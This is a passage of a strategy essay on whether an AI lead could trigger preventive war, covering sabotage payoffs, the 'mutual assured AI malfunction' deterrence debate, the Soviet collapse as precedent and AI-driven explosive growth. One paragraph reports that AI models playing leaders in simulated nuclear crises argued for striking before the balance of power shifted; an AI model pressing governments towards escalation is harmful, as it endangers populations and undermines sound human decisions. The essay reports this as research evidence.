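The example assumes that the rival is certain the leader will gain the capability and exploit it. Suppose instead that there is only some chance of this, and that otherwise the two sides split the points equally. Suppose too that the rival could halve that chance by sabotaging the leader's AI programme, but would lose 5 points by doing so.

| Chance that the leader gains and exploits the capability | Value to the rival of waiting | Of sabotage | Of fighting now |
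|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 43 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| 90% | 14 | 27 | 20 |

Fighting is better than waiting only if the chance is above 75 per cent, while sabotage is better than waiting if the chance is above 25 per cent. If the risk of escalation raised the expected loss from sabotage to 15 points instead of 5, its threshold would also be 75 per cent. If the rival would lose 90 points in a nuclear war instead of 30, fighting would be worth minus 40. The rival would then start a war only if it expected something worse than losing everything in dispute, such as the death of its leaders.

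Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries in AI have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think a similar gamble is most likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

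Governments might also ask AI systems for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In every game that involved a shift in power, models argued for acting before the balance changed. This is weak evidence about real decisions, because at least one scenario included an explicit warning to the model that the opportunity might not come again. But it suggests that an AI adviser would not necessarily calm a frightened government.

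### Could the leader promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that an American government might be strongly tempted to break a public promise of restraint. Doing so would damage its reputation, but lasting dominance might seem well worth it, and American voters might not object. Another obstacle is that intentions change. A rival might trust the present government but not its successor, or might expect any government to become more aggressive once it could act without fear.

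Patell and Guest consider measures that would make an attack on a rival's survival difficult or impossible, including hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Some of these measures depend on technology that does not exist. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power.

A rival is unlikely to be that certain, which makes the task easier. It would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If a rival gave each of these a 60 per cent chance, assuming the one before it, the combined chance would be 22 per cent, just too low in the example above to justify even sabotage with little downside for the rival. Modest reassurance might therefore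 prevent a war even if the rival remained suspicious.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that countries should agree to share power before anyone knows who will win, because at that stage a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. This explains why both sides might sign early, but it does not solve Powell's problem, because the winner would still have to keep its word.

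### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a response that does not rely on the leader's good intentions. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The methods range from covertly degrading a model's training to physically damaging data centres.

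MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it requires a state to act before its rival's AI becomes dangerous rather than respond after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison favours the paper's case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Yet the United States has held back even against a rival that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow, but President Johnson decided against it shortly before China's first test.

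A state would first have to know that its rival was close to superintelligence. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the result. The Modern War Institute essay points out that superintelligence would probably leave no such trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty of detection its central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rival AI projects is already routine, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that inspections could eventually supplement espionage.

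The red line is also hard to place. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that this process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that deterrence can work with vague red lines, as it has against cyberattacks on the American power grid.

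Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects the opposite problem, an advance made in many steps, each too small to justify an attack. OpenAI's figures for October 2026, which showed its agents doing well at some research tasks and badly at others, are consistent with this. A company might cross the red line without anyone being able to say when. Vague red lines also work better when the forbidden act is unmistakable, and a blackout is much easier to notice than a change in how a company does research.

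Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile.

Sabotage can be imperfect because its aim is to delay, but it would have to be extensive. In Cotra's simple model of AI research, destroying half the computing power used for experiments would slow the search for better methods to 71 per cent of its former speed, and destroying nine-tenths would slow it to 32 per cent. The effect would be larger if the researchers were AI systems running on the same chips. A country could reduce the damage by dispersing its computers, though this would cost money and might slow its research.

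Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether threatening to destroy a country's AI programme would deter the country at all. They argue that it would lose about as much by giving up the programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push the country towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. These effects would be useful but would fall short of deterrence.

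The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. If each country were constantly looking for signs that the other was about to pull ahead, a false alarm could start a war. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it more manageable. They are probably right that a frightened government would consider sabotage whether or not it had heard of MAIM. But presenting sabotage as legitimate self-defence could make governments use it sooner.

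In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are only months apart in AI. If they are right, both countries have much less reason to attack.

### Alerts, sabotage or limits

A state that feared a disarming strike could put its missiles on hair-trigger alert without its rival's cooperation, if it had the sensors and crews. In the earlier example of a strike with a 99 per cent chance of success, suppose alert forces had a one in five chance of launching before the warheads arrived. The attacker's chance of success would fall to 79 per cent, and the prize would have to be worth 6.5 cities instead of 1.2. But the risk of accidental war would be higher for as long as the alert lasted. North Korea went further in its declared policy in 2022, announcing that a nuclear strike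 would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

Sabotage risks a clash at a particular moment but could leave nuclear forces at their usual readiness. It is most attractive to a state that can act covertly and expects a delay of a year or two to restore the balance. It is less useful to a state with no AI of its own, which would have to repeat the attack indefinitely. A cyberattack meant for a data centre could do great harm if it spread to military networks, because the leading state might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

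*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends more effort on resilience, so that attacking a country's AI would gain little and a rival's advance would be less frightening. Mazarr recommends the same, along with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent of this resilience would be more submarines, decoys and backup communications, which reduce the leader's chance of disarming its rival without requiring anyone to launch quickly.

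Negotiated limits could lower the danger further, but a limit on AI itself would be hard to verify. In another chapter of the volume with Fearon's essay, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Limits on orbital interceptors or undersea sensor networks would be easier to verify, because other countries can count satellites and look for equipment on the seabed. These limits would also ease Powell's problem, because a leader that broke them would need years to build the missing hardware, and its rival could respond in the meantime. But hardware limits would not restrain a leader that found its rival's launchers by running better software on pictures it already had.

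## Does the Soviet collapse show that a nuclear power can be outcompeted?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it still had thousands of nuclear warheads that the United States could not have destroyed in a first strike. In little more than two years, it had lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then the 14 republics outside Russia, although nobody had invaded or disarmed it. A secure second strike therefore does not guarantee that a state will survive a long competition, and a country far ahead in AI might defeat a nuclear rival without being able to destroy its arsenal.

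If the United States and its allies outcompeted the Soviet Union, some other country might do the same to a nuclear rival. The precedent is much weaker if Soviet leaders wrecked a state that could have carried on for decades. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) found that two decades of research had brought scholars no closer to agreement on many important aspects of these events.

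### How the Soviet Union fell behind

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue in detail that economic pressure drove Soviet policy. Soviet growth slowed steadily after 1960 and then sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, a slightly smaller gap with Germany had alarmed British leaders. The Soviet Union was in a worse position because its economy had never come close to matching America's, and it could remain a credible challenger only by catching up.

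The gap in technology was wider. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million. Soviet officers still trusted their existing weapons, but they expected the next generation to depend on microelectronics that Soviet industry could not supply. The Soviet Union could not easily fix this by spending more on research, because by Gorbachev's account the armed forces already took 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

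Western firms were also increasingly forming alliances to share the cost of research. In information technology and biotechnology, the number of reported alliances rose from about seven a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. More than 90 per cent of these were within Western Europe, Japan and North America. The Soviet Union had to develop and make nearly everything inside its own bloc, where no country could match Western technology.

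Its allies were expensive too. The Soviet Union sent Eastern Europe oil and raw materials that it could have sold for hard currency, and in return received goods that few other countries would have bought. After the Solidarity movement challenged Poland's government in 1980–81, it also had to fund large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria.

### How large was the economy, and how heavy was the burden?

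Nobody knows exactly how large the Soviet economy was. According to official Soviet statistics, national income was about two-thirds of the American level. The CIA reworked the official data and estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970. Many economists, including some at the CIA, considered that figure much too high. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated about 44 per cent for 1970 and about a third for 1990.

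The estimates differ largely because officials, not markets, set Soviet prices, so economists had to decide what Soviet goods were worth. Valuing a Soviet tractor like an American one makes the economy look larger than it was if the Soviet one broke down much sooner. The statistics also counted some useless goods as output.

Estimates of Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s range from 15 to 20 per cent of output, several times the American share. The CIA estimated 15 per cent for 1980. The economist Clifford Gaddy instead used the share of the workforce employed in the defence sector and arrived at 20 per cent.

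A smaller Soviet economy also implies a heavier defence burden. If Soviet output was 55 per cent of America's and defence took 15 per cent of it, the armed forces cost the equivalent of about 8 per cent of American output. If Soviet output was only 40 per cent of America's, the same forces took about 21 per cent of Soviet output.

### From decline to retreat

Soviet leaders noticed the problem before Gorbachev took office. In 1980–81 they privately ruled out invading Poland, partly because they thought the Soviet Union could not afford it. Gorbachev at first tried to solve the problem through faster economic growth. He planned higher military spending and approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan. In October 1986 he warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our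 capabilities". By 1988 his attempt to speed up the economy had clearly failed, and that December he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops.

Robert English gives more credit to ideas. In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), he traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to a circle of liberal academics and officials who wanted the country to join the West instead of opposing it. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), a direct reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, he accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was sufficient. He thinks most of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through indefinitely.

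Brooks and Wohlforth tested how much Gorbachev's ideas mattered by looking at officials who did not share them. If his ideas had been decisive, conservatives should have fought the cuts to military spending and foreign commitments. Instead, many of them accepted that the cuts were necessary. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who became Gorbachev's defence minister, recalled agreeing as early as 1985 that defence spending left nothing to invest in the economy. This evidence is useful, but much of it comes from interviews and memoirs of the 1990s, when former officials knew the outcome and had reason to avoid blame for it.

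The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) say they never claimed that decline made retreat inevitable, only that it made retreat the most likely response. They also concede that Gorbachev would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its people had not overthrown their governments. Moscow had become less willing to make sacrifices to stop them.

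### Why the retreat became a collapse

Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain the Soviet retreat abroad, not the breakup of the Soviet Union. Yazov accepted the need for retreat, but in August 1991 he joined a coup meant to prevent the breakup. Slower economic growth alone would also have weakened the Soviet Union only gradually relative to America. If Soviet output had been half of America's in 1985 and had kept growing 1 percentage point a year more slowly, it would still have been about 41 per cent of America's twenty years later.

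What actually happened was much faster, as the figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected show.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | +4.1% | +1.3% | +2.1% | +1.5% | −12% | −13% |
| Budget deficit as a share of output | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Internal debt as a share of output | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% | 55% | not known |

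Soviet output did not fall steeply until 1990, after several years of reform and the loss of Eastern Europe. The deficit had been growing since 1987. This timing fits the economist Anders Åslund's view, included in Deudney and Ikenberry's survey, that state socialism was bound to perform badly but Gorbachev's ill-conceived reforms turned poor performance into a crisis.

Two historians put even more weight on Gorbachev's choices. Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), describes the Soviet Union of 1985 as stagnant but stable. In his account, Gorbachev destroyed it by accident when he weakened the Communist Party, which held the republics together. Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse* (2021), blames the collapse on economic reforms that ruined the state's finances and on the Russian republic under Boris Yeltsin, which took power and revenue from the Soviet government.

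Nationalism then gave the republics an alternative to Soviet rule. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose it in December 1991. Nuclear weapons did not help Moscow hold the union together, since it could hardly threaten to bomb its own citizens.

The fall in oil prices is another possible cause. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, dated the collapse from September 1985, when Saudi Arabia decided to pump more oil. World prices roughly halved the next year, which cost the Soviet Union money it needed to import grain. But oil alone doesn't explain the timing well, because Soviet hard-currency payments were still slightly in surplus in 1986, and the largest deficits came in 1989 and 1990. The government could delay the effects by borrowing and importing less, but cheap oil left it with less money to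 cover the cost of failed reforms.

Many Soviet citizens also lost faith in communism. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* argues that Gorbachev's policy of openness led educated citizens to examine their country's past, and that many concluded communism had been a tragic mistake. Competition with the West probably contributed too, because the comparison with Western living standards made communism's failure hard to deny.

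The most plausible reading is that competition made the old policy unaffordable, while reform, nationalism and loss of belief turned a retreat into a collapse. On this reading, the West outcompeted the Soviet Union in the sense that it forced it to change course, but it did not determine what happened next.

### Did "Star Wars" bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Many Americans credit the Soviet collapse to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". President Reagan announced what became SDI, a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, in March 1983. Its admirers say the Soviet Union realised it could not afford to compete and gave up. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, still believes the programme played some part in the end of the Soviet Union. He studied memoirs, interviews and Soviet documents for *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The political scientist Henry Nau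 sees SDI as one part of a wider American push that also included more military spending, economic recovery and a confident defence of Western ideas.

Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that most writing on SDI relies on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet sources, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

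The Soviet government did approve a large response to SDI in July 1985, covering missile defences on the ground and in space, along with weapons to attack satellites. But the decision committed the country only to research, so that it could choose by 1995 whether to deploy anything. Most of the projects were older than SDI. Work on a space-based laser called Skif, for example, had begun in 1976. Defence companies had bundled existing projects into the new programme to make their funding safer, and most of the projects never got beyond paper.

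The Soviet Union soon moved to cheaper methods. A commission of scientists and officers had already concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In 1987 the government approved plans for missiles with a shorter boost phase, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, new decoys, and weapons to shoot down American satellites. It kept most of the missile changes as contingency plans because the United States never deployed the defences they were meant to beat.

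Podvig concludes that SDI put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy. Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving money from weapons to civilian industry until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. The programme also hindered arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. The two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles the following year, after the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on limits to SDI. By then Soviet planners were confident that they could defeat the system cheaply.

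These documents are strong evidence of what the Soviet Union planned and built, but weaker evidence of what its leaders feared. Gorbachev warned about another round of the arms race a week before Reykjavik, and he may well have had SDI in mind. But Soviet officers were already worried about American microelectronics, and would have been even if Reagan had never given his speech. SDI probably added a little to a fear that had much broader causes.

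Russia continued work on one of the Soviet countermeasures to American missile defence after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet engineers started work in 1987 on Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead, and flew the glider twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004. Avangard was probably developed from it. If so, the American programme intended to make Soviet missiles obsolete helped to produce a new type of Russian missile, which took more than 30 years to enter service.

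### Did nuclear weapons make it safe to retreat?

Eastern Europe had been a buffer for the Soviet Union. Germany had invaded Russia twice in 30 years, and after 1945 Stalin wanted any future war to begin as far west as possible. A government that still feared invasion would have found it very hard to give that territory up.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in a 1995 book chapter that nuclear weapons had removed much of this fear. Because the Soviet Union could destroy any invader, it no longer needed Poland and East Germany to protect it, so Gorbachev could let them go and concentrate on reform at home. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry make a similar argument in *Pushing and pulling* (2011), and add that nuclear weapons had made Soviet expansion too dangerous. Craig goes further in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* (2012), arguing that an account of the collapse must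 put the nuclear revolution at its centre to answer the larger questions.

The argument also helps explain why the Soviet Union did not fight. In Powell's theory, a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer war now to worse terms later. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had an enormous army in the middle of Europe and good reason to expect to fall further behind. But a war could have destroyed it within hours, while retreat left it safe from invasion.

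Nuclear weapons cannot explain why the Soviet Union retreated when it did. It had reached rough nuclear parity by about 1970, yet it held on to Eastern Europe for almost 20 more years. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore attribute the retreat to the economy and treat the arsenal as a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier to accept. Deudney and Ikenberry also stress that the Soviet Union's neighbours had become much less aggressive, so nuclear weapons were not its only source of safety. Some Soviet officials doubted that their second strike would stay secure. The Soviet Union retreated anyway, which suggests either that these doubts were mild or that the economic pressure was very strong.

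The case therefore partly supports the nuclear revolution thesis. Waltz and Jervis would expect territory to matter less to a state with a secure second strike, and in the end it did. But they would also expect such a state to need far less military power than the Soviet Union bought. Much of its defence spending went on conventional forces that it would hardly have needed just to deter an attack. If the thesis is right, the part of the competition that hurt the Soviet Union most was largely unnecessary, and a government that believed Waltz might have avoided it.

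### What the winners could and could not impose

The West got much of what it wanted. Germany reunited inside NATO, and the Soviet-led alliance dissolved while NATO survived. Brooks and Wohlforth describe this as a Soviet defeat on Western terms. But the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, and nobody tried to drive them out. Instead, West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards their departure and to lend another 3 billion without interest.

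The United States did not seek the breakup of the Soviet Union either. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukraine's parliament against "suicidal nationalism", partly because American officials feared what might happen to the nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved four months later, so its collapse is poor evidence that a leading state can choose what happens to a nuclear rival.

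Much of the country also survived as Russia, which kept about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's territory and half its population. In *Structure Amid Change*, Budjeryn (2026) explains that Russia also inherited the Soviet arsenal and permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and credits arms control agreements and norms against the spread of nuclear weapons with keeping the arsenal in one country's hands.

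During the 1990s Russia's economy shrank, and its army lost a war in Chechnya, a small region inside its own borders. No foreign power invaded. But NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 over Russia's objections. Russia's nuclear weapons still deterred an attack on Russia, but they could not stop its former allies from joining NATO, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Hungary's membership would not have been credible.

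### How far does one case generalise?

Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, stresses that neither the end of the Cold War nor the Soviet breakup had to happen as it did. A different general secretary in 1985 might have avoided reform, or used force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, recommends comparing the Cold War with other rivalries that threatened to end in war, but few of those were between two nuclear powers, and neither power collapsed in any of those few.

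Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation limits how far the Soviet case applies to other countries. They argue that the Soviet Union was unusually sensitive to decline because it had a single, much richer rival, had always been the challenger, carried a very expensive empire and was falling behind just as technology became more costly to develop. They call this combination unique in modern history. China today also has one main rival, but it trades with most of the world, makes much of the world's electronics and spends a far smaller share of its output on defence than the Soviet Union did. Its economy would be much harder to isolate than the Soviet economy was.

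North Korea has lost its economic competition by a far larger margin than the Soviet Union did, yet the Kim family still rules. South Korea's economy is dozens of times as large as the North's. A famine in the 1990s, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, killed at least several hundred thousand people. The regime has had Chinese help, but it has also refused to loosen its control as Gorbachev did. A government willing to keep its people poor and isolated can apparently survive being outcompeted for a very long time.

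The Soviet Union also fell behind slowly, by about a percentage point a year, so its leaders could spend years arguing about what to do. If AI made one country's economy grow several times as fast as its rival's, the gap would be obvious much sooner, and the rival's government would have far less time to adapt.

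## Could an AI-driven economic lead be decisive while rivals keep their weapons?

If two economies start out equal and one grows 30 per cent a year while the other grows 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. The Soviet Union fell behind by only about a percentage point a year. A country that pulled ahead this fast might get most of what it wanted from its nuclear rivals without disabling their weapons, because it could outspend them on everything else. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) discusses whether AI could separate the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did.

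### How one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the argument in most detail. Today a country can't use its wealth to produce many more workers. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which will produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so a large economy would grow faster than a small one.

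Suppose two countries neither trade nor share technology, and each grows at a rate proportional to its output. The larger starts with twice the smaller's output, so it initially grows at 5 per cent a year while the smaller grows at 2.5 per cent. The larger has three times the smaller's output after ten years, five times after 15 and 21 times after 19. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 20, so it must stop holding before then, but the gap could already be enormous.

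Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to win such a contest. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

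Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its earlier level. But an economy that doubled every year would return to that level in about 19 months.

A winning bloc could also split. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, 26 of the winners could later outgrow the other 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join, although a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

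### Would growth be that fast?

Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* called growth of 30 per cent a year "wholly unprecedented" but found explosive growth plausible by 2100. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast for a rich country, but one quarter is little evidence of a lasting acceleration. The official first estimate, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put the figure at 3.4 per cent, up from only 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter.

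The main reason to expect slower growth is that production depends on "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, so unlimited output of some is worth little while people do the rest at the old pace. With the value they use for how easily one task can substitute for another, output would rise by only about 35 per cent if AI made half of all work free and the other half carried on as before. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 2.7-fold. Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would raise output 14-fold, which would require AI to make about 84 per cent of work free.

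Jones and Tonetti simulated economic growth under two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, it passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Even if a country grew at 8 per cent a year for ten years while an equally large rival grew at 3 per cent, its economy would end up only 1.6 times as large as the rival's.

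In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by contrast, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a simulation in which growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon AI can take over the last tasks people do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the AI's work as the link most likely to remain, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and computing power.

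The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. That looks too low now that AI does a growing share of software and research work. But even a correct forecast for the whole economy could be a poor guide to military power. If a country's factory output grew by 30 per cent a year while its hospitals and schools barely changed, its overall growth would be modest, but its capacity to make weapons would expand rapidly.

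### How a delay changes the result

The tenfold gap depends on the rival getting almost no benefit from the new technology for ten years. The table shows how far ahead a leader growing at 30 per cent a year would be if the rival got some benefit. Both economies start at the same size, and a rival that adopts the technology late grows at 3 per cent a year until it does.

| The rival's growth | Leader's output after ten years, as a multiple of the rival's |
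|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 10.3 |
| 15% throughout | 3.4 |
| 30% after a five-year delay | 3.2 |
| 30% after a two-year delay | 1.6 |
| 30% after a seven-month delay | 1.15 |

A rival that stays two years behind trails by roughly as much as the leader grows in two years. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines and factories might double every year once AI can do all human work. If output also doubled every year, a two-year delay would leave the leader's economy four times as large as the rival's. If output doubled every six months, the leader's economy would be 16 times as large.

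Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to its argument. If American companies had the best AI, their quickest way to profit from it would be to sell its services to countries that already have factories and workers. American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots, for example, but the robots and the factories would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the business instead. Forethought thinks an American-led bloc is more likely to restrict sales to authoritarian countries, by extending its existing controls on chip exports.

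A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would stop leaking once AI systems did all the research, because no human researchers would be left to change jobs or spy. A head start of years, or perhaps only months, might then be enough. This argument is good for research secrets but weaker for products, since a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

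*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), modelled a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The leader began with a head start of three to 24 months. In 39 to 62 per cent of simulations, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. In about 20 per cent, the follower's economy tended to catch up.

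These percentages are not probabilities. In 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, the leader's technological lead was self-reinforcing. Sytsma sampled the strength of that effect uniformly from a range in which more than 60 per cent of the values make a lead grow, so much of the result comes from the choice of range. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma warns in a summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model measures income, not military or geopolitical power.

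### What a tenfold lead could buy

Suppose the leader has ten times its rival's output and spends 3 per cent of it on its armed forces. The rival would have to spend 30 per cent of its output to match that, twice the CIA's estimate of the Soviet burden in 1980. The leader could have far stronger conventional forces and still pay for undersea sensors, radar satellites and orbital interceptors. In the earlier Chinese silo example, the United States had to spend about $11 to cancel each dollar China spent on missiles. A country with ten times its rival's income could afford that almost as easily as its rival could afford the missiles. Growth could therefore make possible the disarming strike that Pimpale describes, even if weapons never became cheaper.

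The leader would also be the largest customer for almost every other country. It could offer allies access to its markets and technology, and a government that sided with the rival would risk losing both. The rival might lose its partners one by one, as the Soviet Union did. Control of chips, robots and medicines would give the leader further leverage, although countries with essential factories would have some leverage over it too.

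Space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have resources that no economy on Earth could match. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize 90 per cent of space resources or only 60 per cent. A rival could not easily use nuclear threats to claim a share, because no single space launch would threaten its survival. It could still attack satellites and launch sites, which would be much easier to reach than equipment near the Sun.

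The leading state might hire away its rival's scientists, buy its companies, fund its opposition groups or spread persuasive AI propaganda there. But Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that states have a very mixed record, at best, of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks. AI might make these methods more effective, but a frightened government could close its borders and its internet.

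### Fighting below the nuclear threshold

Conventional superiority is most useful if a state can fight without starting a nuclear war. The stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965, implies that states sometimes can. When two states each have a secure second strike, neither can credibly threaten nuclear war over a small dispute, so the one with stronger conventional forces has the advantage.

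In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought for about two months to recover them but did not send its forces across the line. Both governments used force but kept the fighting limited. A state with a large lead in AI might hope to fight limited wars like this over disputed islands, shipping lanes or a rival's distant allies, and usually win.

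The risk of escalation would still add up. If each clash had a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance over 20 clashes would be nearly 10 per cent. The weaker state can also exploit the paradox. Russia's nuclear weapons kept NATO's armies out of Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, as Russia had expected.

### Russia and North Korea

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, according to Winter-Levy. Yet by mid-2026 more than four years of Western sanctions and military aid to Ukraine had not made Russia end its invasion. Russia can always take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war if an issue matters enough to it. But it could not stop the West from arming Ukraine, freezing about $300 billion of Russian reserves, or admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO.

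The United States has not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, even though the American economy is roughly a thousand times larger. South Korea's central bank estimated North Korea's 2025 output at $26.6 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. If the American economy grew at 30 per cent a year and Russia's at 3 per cent, it would take about 18 years for the gap between them to become as large as the current gap between the United States and North Korea.

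These cases don't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because a determined government can be very hard to coerce even without them. North Korea defied the United States for decades before its first nuclear test, in 2006. Winter-Levy pointed out that North Vietnam and the Taliban outlasted the United States without nuclear weapons.

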